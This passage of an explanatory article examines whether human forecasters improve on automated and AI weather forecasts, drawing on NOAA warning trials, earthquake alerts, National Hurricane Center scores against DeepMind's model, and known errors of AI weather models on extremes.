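The forecasters filled in workload questionnaires, but the paper's statistics on their work come from software logs. The researchers also observed that extra work arose when the software lost track of storms that merged or split, which happened often. In 2015 forecasters tended to take over these storms themselves, which brought back work that the automation was meant to remove. The researchers gave them tools to repair broken tracks in 2016 and added a better tracking program in 2017, which seemed to help considerably.

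In 2015 the software marked so many areas of rotation as possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted them and started again. They recommended making tornado forecasts by hand, and did so in 2016 and 2017. One forecaster can maintain four or five at once, which is usually enough. Karstens and colleagues cite an analysis of the busiest moments at local offices, in which about 93% involved no more than four simultaneous tornado warnings and about 97% no more than five.

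Forecasters were more willing to use automation for severe thunderstorms. In 2015 they made about 60% of all forecasts manually. In 2016 they let the software control the area in more than 80% of forecasts, though that figure covers only hazards with automated guidance. They left minor storms to the software and took control of the most dangerous ones.

When the forecasters used the software's first guess, they rewrote the discussion or altered the probability trend more than 80% of the time, but changed the outlined area in only 10% to 20% of cases. They accepted about 5% of the software's probabilities in 2016 and 30% in 2017, after the software began to predict how the probability would rise and fall.

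The evidence on whether these changes improved the forecasts is mixed. In the 2014 trial, automated forecasts showed potential to give more reliable probabilities and smaller false-alarm areas, but they scored worse than the forecasters' own on other measures. A later comparison found that ProbSevere's automatic warning areas had similar hit rates to official warnings at the same lead times. It included only areas containing or nearest to a reported storm, so it can't show how many needless warnings the software would have issued on its own.

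Emergency managers cared most about the forecaster's written discussion, which the software did not provide. In 2017 all six gave it 10 out of 10 for importance, ahead of the storm's arrival time and the probability. Some of the fastest forecasters issued the map first and added the discussion immediately afterwards, so that writing it did not hold up the warning.

In *Quasi-Operational Testing of Real-Time Storm-Longevity Prediction via Machine Learning*, McGovern, Karstens and colleagues (2019) tested real-time predictions of how long a storm would last. Such a prediction could help a forecaster decide how long a warning should run.

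### Warning before the storm forms

Warn-on-Forecast, the main new system for severe storms in 2025 and 2026, uses a physics-based ensemble to repeatedly predict individual storms over the next few hours, so forecasters don't have to wait for a storm to show rotation on radar. It moved to the Weather Service for demonstration use in 2025, according to *2025 In a Flash*, the annual report of NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory. That March, forecasters using it alerted emergency crews in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado.

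The laboratory claims the system can give up to two hours' lead time, which describes its best results, not its average. If such notice became common, the argument about delay would be much weaker, because ten minutes of review would use 8% of a two-hour lead, compared with 83% of a twelve-minute one. Forecasts made two hours ahead would also be less certain, so a forecaster's judgement would probably matter more.

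In its reply to Bewley and colleagues, NOAA said it was also working to build automated hazard probabilities into its warning software as a "recommender", to improve accuracy, consistency and lead times. A recommender would give the forecaster a draft to accept or change, much as in the testbed. If a good draft appears while the forecaster is already studying the storm, accepting it could take less time than writing a warning from scratch.

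### Why earthquake alerts leave people out

Earthquake early warnings go out without human review. In Japan and on the US west coast, computers detect the first waves from an earthquake, estimate its size and send alerts to phones.

Earthquake shaking can arrive before a person has time to approve an alert. The waves that do most of the shaking travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they reach a city 70 kilometres away in about 20 seconds. Sensors and software need several of those seconds to recognise the earthquake. The quickest forecaster in the 2014 testbed trial took 30 seconds, and even someone that fast would approve the alert after the shaking had arrived.

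Automatic alerts can be badly wrong. On August 8, 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency's system warned of violent shaking around Nara from a magnitude 7.8 earthquake. The system had combined noise from a seabed sensor with a tiny earthquake that happened at the same time. The alert stopped bullet trains, and the agency apologised. A person checking the readings might have spotted the error, but the delay from requiring that check would have made every correct alert for nearby cities useless.

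Tornado forecasters are rarely in that position. They can usually see the parent storm on radar before they need to warn, and often they have expected it for hours. A tornado watch tells people that conditions favour tornadoes, and the Storm Prediction Center, the Weather Service's national office for severe weather, aims to issue one at least two hours before the first tornado. Forecasters can do much of their thinking in that time. A forecaster who has followed a storm for half an hour may need only seconds to judge a new automatic alert about it, while one who has just sat down may need several minutes.

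An earthquake alert is sent after the earthquake has begun, but most tornado warnings predict that a threatening storm will produce a tornado, and even experienced forecasters are usually wrong when they make that prediction. Results from the 2015 testbed trial suggest that software that warned about every rotating storm might produce many more false alarms.

The comparison works better once a tornado is on the ground. Weather radar can sometimes detect the debris it lifts, so software could respond to evidence of a tornado instead of a forecast of one. In the Dallas–Fort Worth case, an automatic alert two minutes after touchdown would have come five minutes before the forecaster's warning, if the radar had detected the tornado by then.

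## Do forecasters improve on AI forecasts?

In the 2025 hurricane season, forecasters at the U.S. National Hurricane Center were worse than the best AI model at predicting where storms would go, but about as good or better at predicting how strong they would become. Every year the center scores its own forecasts alongside those of the models its staff consulted, and Cangialosi and colleagues published the 2025 scores on March 30, 2026. The center was using machine-learning models by the 2025 season, so the scores include well over a hundred comparisons in each ocean between a person's forecast and an AI model's for the same storm at the same hour.

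### How the center keeps score

While a storm is active, forecasters predict its position and highest sustained wind at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, staff review the observations and produce a "best track", their final estimate of the storm's position and strength. The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position. The intensity error is the absolute difference between the predicted and best-track wind speeds, in knots.

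An average miss of 50 nautical miles might be good for an erratic storm and poor for one that moves in a straight line. The center therefore also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than a baseline's:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a simple statistical program that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms. It uses no information about the present atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, CLIPER5's 48-hour forecasts missed by 191.0 nautical miles on average and the official forecasts by 49.2, so the official skill was

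100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 = 74%.

Google DeepMind's model missed by 41.4 nautical miles, which gives it a skill of 78%.

Those averages all cover the same 135 forecasts. The center compares models only on identical cases, because a model that was offline during the hardest storm would otherwise look better than its rivals. The official forecast's mean error was 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 of the season's 48-hour forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 for which every model in the comparison was available. Comparing DeepMind's 41.4 with the 53.4 would overstate the model's lead by about half.

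### Track: the model was ahead

The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Their mean track error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and was below the average of the previous five years at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific the center issued 298 forecasts and set accuracy records from 24 to 120 hours. So the forecasters had a good year, and DeepMind's model still beat them over much of the range. The table gives mean track errors in nautical miles on identical cases:

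| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | E. Pacific, official | E. Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

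In the Atlantic, the model's average error was 4% smaller than the forecasters' at 12 hours and 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. At 72 hours the gap was 15 nautical miles, or 28 kilometres. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's lead from 12 to 72 hours as slight, which fits only the 12-hour figure. At five days the forecasters were 3% better. In the eastern Pacific the two were about level for the first day and a half. The model's lead then grew, and at four days its error was 27% smaller.

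ECMWF's machine-learning model, which is missing from the center's tables, also had lower track errors than the official forecast across the two oceans combined, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett asks people to focus on the official forecast because verification over many storms shows it "surpassing any individual model forecast". The center's own tables show that this was not true of track forecasts in 2025. The official forecast did have a smaller average track error that year than every physics-based model in the comparison, at every lead time and in both oceans. Over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, it also had about 5% more skill in the Atlantic than ECMWF's model, the best of that group. Hogsett's statement seems to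 have been fair before the comparison included DeepMind's model.

CLIPER5 is also a strange baseline for deciding whether people should edit a model's output. Some critics have argued that the center should judge its forecasters against a blend of models instead. The center defends CLIPER5 with an unpublished study in which that program's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official errors at 24 hours, though only 23% at 120 hours. That is a reason to use it for measuring how difficult a season was. To find out what a forecaster adds to a model, the natural baseline is the model. With DeepMind's model as the baseline, the official skill for Atlantic tracks at 48 hours was

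100 × (41.4 − 49.2) / 41.4 = −19%.

A negative value means that copying the model's track unchanged would have given a more accurate forecast on average.

### The record before AI models

Nobody knew in June 2025 that DeepMind's model would be the most accurate. The guidance forecasters trusted was HCCA, software that combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their usual biases. For Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, the official forecast's error was about 6% smaller than HCCA's at 48 hours and 7% smaller at 72 hours. The two were equally accurate at 12 hours, and HCCA was 4% better at 120 hours.

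Even that modest gain may come partly from DeepMind's model. The center added the model to some of its blends only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), but forecasters could consult it a year earlier. Over 2023 to 2025 as a whole, official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best automatic blends.

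So forecasters were struggling to beat good software before AI models arrived. Mass's complaint about hand-edited temperature forecasts applies, roughly, to hurricane tracks too.

Errors in official Atlantic hurricane track forecasts one to three days ahead have nevertheless fallen by about 75% in a couple of decades. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Michael Brennan, the center's director, says intensity errors are about half what they were at the time of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He credits better models and data from satellites and aircraft. If forecasters roughly match an automatic blend, most of the improvement in track forecasts probably also came from better models and data.

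Hurricanes are also a favourable case for human forecasters, because a few specialists concentrate on a handful of storms and aircraft fly into some of them to take measurements. An office that edits a week of temperatures for a whole region can't give each number that much attention. Forecasters who can't beat the best software on a hurricane's track are unlikely to reliably beat it on daily maximum temperatures in an ordinary week, although the hurricane scores don't test this.

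### Strength, and sudden strengthening

Forecasters did better at predicting how strong a storm's winds would be. The table gives mean intensity errors in knots, again on identical cases:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | E. Pacific, official | E. Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
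| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, the model and the forecasters did about equally well. The model was more accurate at three of the eight lead times and the forecasters at four, two of them by a tenth of a knot. The center's final table does not support Local 10's report that DeepMind had the better Atlantic intensity forecasts at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters were more accurate at all eight lead times, and at 60 hours their average error was 21% smaller than the model's.

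In this difficult Atlantic season, official intensity errors for forecasts 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40% to 50% larger than their five-year averages. The statistical baseline's errors grew even more, by up to 90%, so official skill relative to that baseline stayed close to its record.

One plausible reason forecasters do better on strength than on track is that the model's strength errors tend to go in the same direction. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* that researchers at the University at Albany found the model usually predicts too little wind. A forecaster who knows this can raise the predicted wind speed. Fresh measurements may help too. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, told the AFP news agency that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's present structure. That would fit with forecasters being about one knot more accurate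 at 12 hours in both oceans, when the storm's current state matters most.

The cases that frighten forecasters most are those of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. The center scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If ten storms intensify rapidly and a forecaster predicts six of them, plus two that never happen, the index is 6 / (6 + 4 + 2), or 0.5. A perfect forecaster would score 1. The index gives no credit for correctly predicting that nothing will happen, which is easy most of the time.

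The official forecast beat all the real-time models on this measure. Most of the published comparisons cover 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model ran only in the last of those seasons, so they show little or nothing about it. But *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) compares Atlantic forecasts for 2025 alone and includes the model. The official forecast had a higher hit rate and a higher index than DeepMind's model, which was about level with HWFI, an older physics-based hurricane model. The comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it doesn't count false alarms for other storms.

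The version of DeepMind's model in these tables is also the average of its ensemble, which is a handicap here. If 20 of 50 predictions have a storm strengthening to 130 knots and the other 30 have it staying at 80, the average is 100 knots, which matches none of them. A forecaster who looks at all 50 can see the danger and forecast 130. When scored on its probabilities instead, DeepMind's ensemble was the best of the systems tested at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, according to Local 10, though it struggled at shorter range. So some of the forecasters' advantage may have come from looking at the ensemble's individual predictions rather than just their average.

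### Steadiness

If the predicted landfall moves 60 miles east in the morning and 60 miles back at midday, a county might order an evacuation and then cancel it.

Forecasters try to avoid large swings in the official track. When a new model run shifts the track, they tend to move the official one part of the way and wait to see whether the next run shows the same shift. Local 10 reports that the National Hurricane Center knows this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate. For example, if the model moves the landfall by 60 miles, a forecaster might move it by 30. If the model is right, the official forecast is 30 miles further off than it needed to be, at least until the next advisory six hours later. If the model swings back, the public has seen only half of the swing.

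Some of DeepMind's lead on track may therefore be a price that the center chose to pay. The tables can't show how much.

From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts of a storm's position four and five days ahead changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the three physics-based models and two blends in the center's comparison. One blend was HCCA, and the other was about as accurate as the official forecasts. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model.

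The evidence on how steady DeepMind's forecasts are comes from single storms, and it conflicts. In September 2026 Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii after its expected track had shifted far to the east in three days. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its predictions jumped around before settling. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A month later, when Hurricane Isaias formed, Brennan cited the AI models' consistency from run to run as a reason to rely on them.

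Steadiness may not require a person, either, since software could average each new run with the previous two. It would treat every shift alike, whereas a forecaster who has just seen new aircraft data might have good reason to accept a shift at once. The question to test is whether forecasters can tell a true shift from a temporary one better than an average can. A score for steadiness alone doesn't test this, because a forecast that never changed would get full marks.

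### Why the scores are not a clean test of review

Forecasters used AI to help make the official forecast. They were using the models in operations from late June 2025, and WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025) reported in September that they were using DeepMind's model to make their forecasts. When the official forecast did well, it was partly because of the model.

This objection does little to weaken the track result. Forecasters had the model's track available and still made larger average errors than the model, so their departures from it must have reduced accuracy overall. The scores can't show how accurate the forecasters would have been without the model, or how often they had good reason to distrust it but turned out to be wrong.

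The comparison of identical cases also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. In the eastern Pacific, it covers 180 of the 262 official forecasts at 12 hours. Comparing identical cases is a fair test of the model's accuracy, but it does not count missing forecasts against the model, even though the center still had to warn people about those early storms.

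The sample is also small. The 193 Atlantic forecasts at 12 hours come from only eleven named storms, and forecasts issued six hours apart for one storm tend to share their errors. A single hurricane can change the ranking. Hurricane Melissa raised the average Atlantic track error of the GFS, NOAA's main physics-based model, by roughly 20% to 30% at four to seven days. Comparing forecasters with the best of a dozen models, picked after the season, is risky too, because the top model has usually had some luck. DeepMind's strong results in both oceans and its lead in 2026 make luck a weaker explanation.

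People also contributed to the model's success. The center worked with Google to train the model on the center's best tracks, which its staff prepare. Forecasters also influence which observations the models receive. When Hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were close together in September 2025, the models' forecasts of Imelda's path differed widely. To get more data into the models, the center had a research jet fly around both storms on the same flight, a strategy it had never tried, according to Reinhart in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. A comparison of the final forecasts doesn't measure this contribution.

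In a cleaner trial, forecasters would record one forecast before seeing the AI model's output and another after, and researchers would compare the accuracy of both with the model's. No agency would want to hide its best guidance from forecasters on duty during a real hurricane, but it could run the trial on recorded storms, as NOAA's testbed did with severe thunderstorms.

### Hurricane Melissa

Both the center and Google DeepMind like to cite Hurricane Melissa, from October 2025. It was hard to predict because the winds steering it were weak and its path depended on how quickly it strengthened. A week before landfall, the models disagreed on where it would go, and DeepMind's was one that had it right, according to Michigan Public (2025). The GFS wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before it reached Jamaica.

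The center issued its first advisory on October 21. Five days before landfall, Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. The forecasters predicted that it would reach 125 knots, Category 4 on the five-step hurricane scale, over western Jamaica.

On October 24, four days before landfall, forecasters predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica. The position they predicted was off by 11 nautical miles.

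Almost three days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predicted that it would reach Category 5. Melissa was then a Category 1 hurricane, and the center had never before forecast Category 5 for a storm that weak.

Melissa struck New Hope, Jamaica, on October 28 with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. The Category 4 forecast had been 35 knots too low, but it gave people warning to prepare for a disaster while the storm still looked unimpressive.

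KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes the Category 5 forecast largely to DeepMind's projections. Reinhart's scores are more mixed. DeepMind's model predicted the track as well as the official forecast or slightly better, but the official forecast had smaller intensity errors than all of the guidance, including DeepMind's, out to four days. The forecasters seem to have taken the model's projections seriously and then improved on its intensity forecasts.

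Forecasters also had to decide which model to rely on. That choice looks easier now than it did in October 2025, when DeepMind's cyclone model was a few months old and the GFS had been in use for decades. An agency that published every model's raw output would have given Jamaicans several wrong tracks along with the right one, but an agency that published only DeepMind's track would have done as well as the forecasters did.

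Melissa is one storm, and it is well known partly because its forecast turned out so well. The same forecasters had much larger track errors for Imelda a few weeks earlier. Hogsett says the traditional models did better than the AI ones for other storms in 2025.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

DeepMind's model extended its lead over the official forecast in predicting storm tracks in 2026. In Franklin's figures up to September 6, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model's five-day track error was as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two predicted intensity about equally well, and the HCCA blend predicted it better than either.

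Isaias formed a month later. From the first advisory, on October 6, the center's forecasters matched their prediction closely to DeepMind's. They forecast a Category 2 hurricane before the system had a name, when many physics-based models were predicting a weaker storm. Three days before landfall, the GFS and ECMWF's model still predicted that it would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model predicted Florida.

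Isaias briefly reached Category 3 before coming ashore near Destin, Florida, on the night of October 9 as a Category 2 hurricane. It killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). Google DeepMind says its model predicted the landfall location to within 60 kilometres throughout the three days before the storm arrived. The firm HurriLab found that the traditional models predicted the storm would arrive more than a day later than it did, and that their track errors were over twice the average of the past five years.

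The forecasters did not pull the forecast back towards the older models, and doing so would have made it much worse. They also improved on the model's intensity forecast again. Brennan told NPR that the official intensity forecast for Isaias was 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's.

The center used to raise its intensity forecasts in steps as a storm grew, so the official forecast often lagged behind the storm's actual intensity. Brennan says forecasters now make bolder predictions early, drawing on evidence from AI models, better physics-based models and their own understanding of a storm's surroundings.

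The Atlantic can't add much more evidence for 2026. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that only one of the Atlantic's ten named storms became a hurricane, and that the season's total storm energy was about 16% of the historical average. Any Atlantic average for strong storms will mostly reflect Isaias. The Pacific should give a better test because it had a record number of storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Franklin's figures cover much of the Pacific season but stop before Isaias.

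Future scores will be harder to interpret for another reason. The more closely forecasters follow DeepMind's model, the more of its errors the official forecast will share, and the closer their scores will be. Similar scores could mean that forecasters checked the model carefully and agreed with it, or that they had stopped checking.

Forecasters still have reason to check the model. Brennan says that it performed poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific in the same year. Forecasters could do no better than leave the model's track for Isaias unchanged, but with Simon they would have needed to recognise that the model was wrong while there was still time to change the forecast.

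## What kinds of weather do AI models get wrong?

DeepMind's bad track for Hurricane Simon may have been an isolated error, but researchers have found others that machine-learning weather models make repeatedly. Repeated errors matter more to the case for review because forecasters can learn to look for them and developers can try to remove them. The most disputed errors involve weather more extreme than anything in the training data.

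### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5, the archive that most AI weather models learn from. For each point on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They collected every value in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

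The team compared HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, with the AI models GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which a Shanghai group developed. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed after about five days.

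The AI models mostly predicted record weather to be less extreme than it was. Their temperatures were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and their winds were too weak in record wind. For all three types of record, the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if each model had a soft limit at each place. Suppose a town's record is 38°C and the model's forecasts level off there. The forecast is then one degree too low when the temperature reaches 39°C, and five degrees too low when it reaches 43°C. In the 2021 heatwave in north-western America, temperatures beat local records by up to 5°C, according to Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. HRES also tended to underestimate record heat and wind, but far less than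 the AI models did.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference arises because a neural network interpolates between weather patterns from its training data, whereas the equations in HRES apply at 43°C just as they do at 38°C.

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same weakness by removing the strongest cyclones from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the model performed substantially better on tropical cyclones when its training included such storms. This tests the effect of missing examples more directly than comparing GraphCast with HRES, since those two models differ in almost everything. But weather that is unprecedented in one place may still resemble examples in a model's training data. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented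 rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had trained on similar storms in other regions.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted how often models miss records altogether. They used weather from 2022, forecasts one to ten days ahead, and versions of the AI models meant for daily operation, including Microsoft's Aurora. The table converts their rates into numbers of correct forecasts and false alarms for every 100 records that occurred:

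| Model | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The AI models missed at least nine in ten wind records. HRES missed about six in ten wind records and roughly half of heat and cold records, but it also predicted nearly two heat records that never happened for each one it predicted correctly.

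### Is the physics-based model better, or just bolder?

The main comparison in the Science Advances study measured errors only where a record had occurred, so it ignored false alarms. Someone who forecast record heat every day would score well in a test that included only days of record heat, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The comparison therefore favours HRES, which predicts extremes more often than the AI models do.

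Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran other checks. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts to see how many false alarms it produced for a given share of records correctly predicted. HRES still did better than GraphCast.

Biegert and colleagues used a score that does count false alarms, and found instead that HRES did considerably worse than the AI models on all three types of record at longer lead times. But that score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. An agency that is more worried about missing a heatwave than about a false alarm would want roughly the opposite weighting.

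Biegert and colleagues separated how much information a forecast contains from how closely its numbers match the weather. If GraphCast forecasts of 36°C have usually been followed by temperatures of 39°C, the forecasts are still informative, and software can learn to correct 36 to 39. After allowing for consistent errors like this, they found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, except that Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after a similar correction, GraphCast outperformed HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time in the comparison.

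Both results are optimistic because the researchers scored the corrections on the same forecasts they had used to fit them. Still, if much of the error is this regular, forecasters wouldn't need to raise every forecast of extreme heat by hand, because software could do it without delaying the release.

### How squared-error training flattens storms

Training a model on squared error blurs the location of weather as well as its strength. Suppose a narrow band of rain will drop 40 millimetres on one of two neighbouring towns and nothing on the other, and each town is equally likely to be hit. Forecasting 20 millimetres for both towns gives an expected squared error of 400 per town, against 800 for picking one town. The averaged forecast has the right total rainfall, but it halves the peak and doubles the wet area. If 30 millimetres is enough to flood either town, one of them is certain to flood,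 but the averaged forecast shows no flood in either.

AI models also tend to smooth out cloud and the narrow belt of violent wind in a storm. On days of low, flat cloud, the sky is usually either overcast or clear, but ECMWF's AIFS Single model tends to predict something in between, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. ECMWF attributes the model's overly smooth maps to squared-error training and says each new version has reduced the problem.

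Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, compared several AI models' forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-west Europe in November 2023. They found that all the models predicted peak winds that were too weak, and none reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along the front that curled back around the storm's centre. The University of Reading's *AI weather forecasts captured Ciarans destructive path* links the weak winds to features like this one. Steep temperature contrasts go with strong winds, so a model that smooths the contrast will tend to weaken the winds.

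AI models made similar errors in two later storms, Éowyn in January 2025 and Amy in October 2025. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) found that ECMWF's AI models predicted both storms' tracks and overall shape well but made the peak winds too weak. As Éowyn crossed Ireland, the winds about 1.5 kilometres up near the storm's centre weakened in the AI forecasts but stayed strong in the physics-based forecast. The central pressure in the AI forecasts was only about 4 hectopascals too high, so a forecaster looking only at a pressure chart would have seen little sign of the problem.

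The exact size of such errors is hard to establish. Few weather stations stood in the path of Amy's strongest winds, and the storm knocked out the one on the Scottish island of Tiree.

The problem is worse for hurricanes. ECMWF's AI model predicted their tracks well in 2025, but Local 10 reports that its intensity forecasts showed practically no skill. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) had already concluded that forecasters could use AI track forecasts directly but needed to correct the intensity forecasts for bias.

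DeepMind's cyclone model did much better on intensity that year. It was trained on 45 years of tropical cyclone records as well as global weather data, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The cyclone records probably helped, because cyclones' maximum winds are too weak in ERA5, and a model trained only on ERA5 will learn to make them too weak as well. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the cyclone records.

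### What ensemble training has fixed

Developers can avoid much of the blurring by training a model to produce a range of forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes a model of this kind, whose training used a version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = (average distance between the predictions and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between the predictions)

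Lower scores are better. The average distance between predictions includes each prediction's distance from itself, which is zero. If 40 millimetres of rain falls on the first of the two towns, an ensemble with two predictions of 20 millimetres for that town scores 20 − 0 = 20. An ensemble with one prediction of zero and one of 40 scores 20 − ½ × 20 = 10. If no rain falls there, the two ensembles again score 20 and 10, so training now favours the second ensemble, which includes the flood.

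Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University quoted by Tandon, calls the models in the Science Advances study an "older generation" and says that newer ensemble models are claimed to capture extremes better. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with records, because those models learn from the same archive. For heat, at least, this expectation now looks too pessimistic. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast on the heat records of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 9% to 17% of the records were hotter than every prediction in WeatherNext 2's ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast's and 39% to 45% for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

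London's temperature on July 19, 2022, was higher than every prediction the physics-based ensemble had made three and a half days earlier.

Wessel's team also checked the forecast probabilities. Heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities nearly matched the observed frequency. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to between 9% and 16%, as low as those of the AI models, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. Since most agencies apply such corrections before publishing forecasts, the AI models' practical advantage is smaller than the raw figures suggest. The study covers one year and does not include record cold or wind.

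AI models still have trouble predicting peak winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, placed the strongest winds of the 2025 cyclones more accurately than GenCast did. But both models underestimated the wind speeds by similar amounts for at least the first several days. Their developers had fine-tuned both on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger cyclone winds than ERA5, yet the predicted strengths stayed close to ERA5's.

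Ensemble training can also introduce faults. Karmouche and colleagues found that individual forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble often show extremes better than AIFS Single does but have noisier pressure lines.

### Rain without cloud

ECMWF says that AIFS has sometimes predicted rain where it predicted no cloud. A physics-based model calculates rain from cloud and moisture, so its rain and cloud forecasts usually agree, but AIFS has no strict rule connecting them. AIFS also keeps predicting tiny amounts of rain over deserts such as the Sahara. Each amount is below about 0.1 millimetres in six hours, but together they could wrongly add nearly 4 millimetres to a ten-day rainfall total.

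Developers can set bounds on a network's output, for instance by resetting negative rainfall to zero or capping cloud cover at 100%. But these bounds apply to each value separately, so they can't prevent a forecast of 5 millimetres of rain from a clear sky, where the rain and cloud values are each possible on their own.

AIFS Single predicted rain day after day at particular points on the map, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and clear skies. The excess was usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. ECMWF found that soil moisture had too much weight in training, which led the network to learn a false connection between soil moisture and rainfall. The centre retrained the model with that weight reduced by a factor of 100, and the false rain disappeared with the new version in July 2025. The new version was about as accurate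 overall as the old one, so average scores would hardly have revealed the fault.

AIFS ENS, the ensemble version, has different problems. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes false temperature and pressure patterns under high ground such as the Andes, mostly after day ten. The ensemble's predictions also differ from each other, on average, more than their errors justify, so the forecast looks less certain than it should. An ECMWF presentation also shows blocky cloud and false snowfall.

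### Gaps between the grid points

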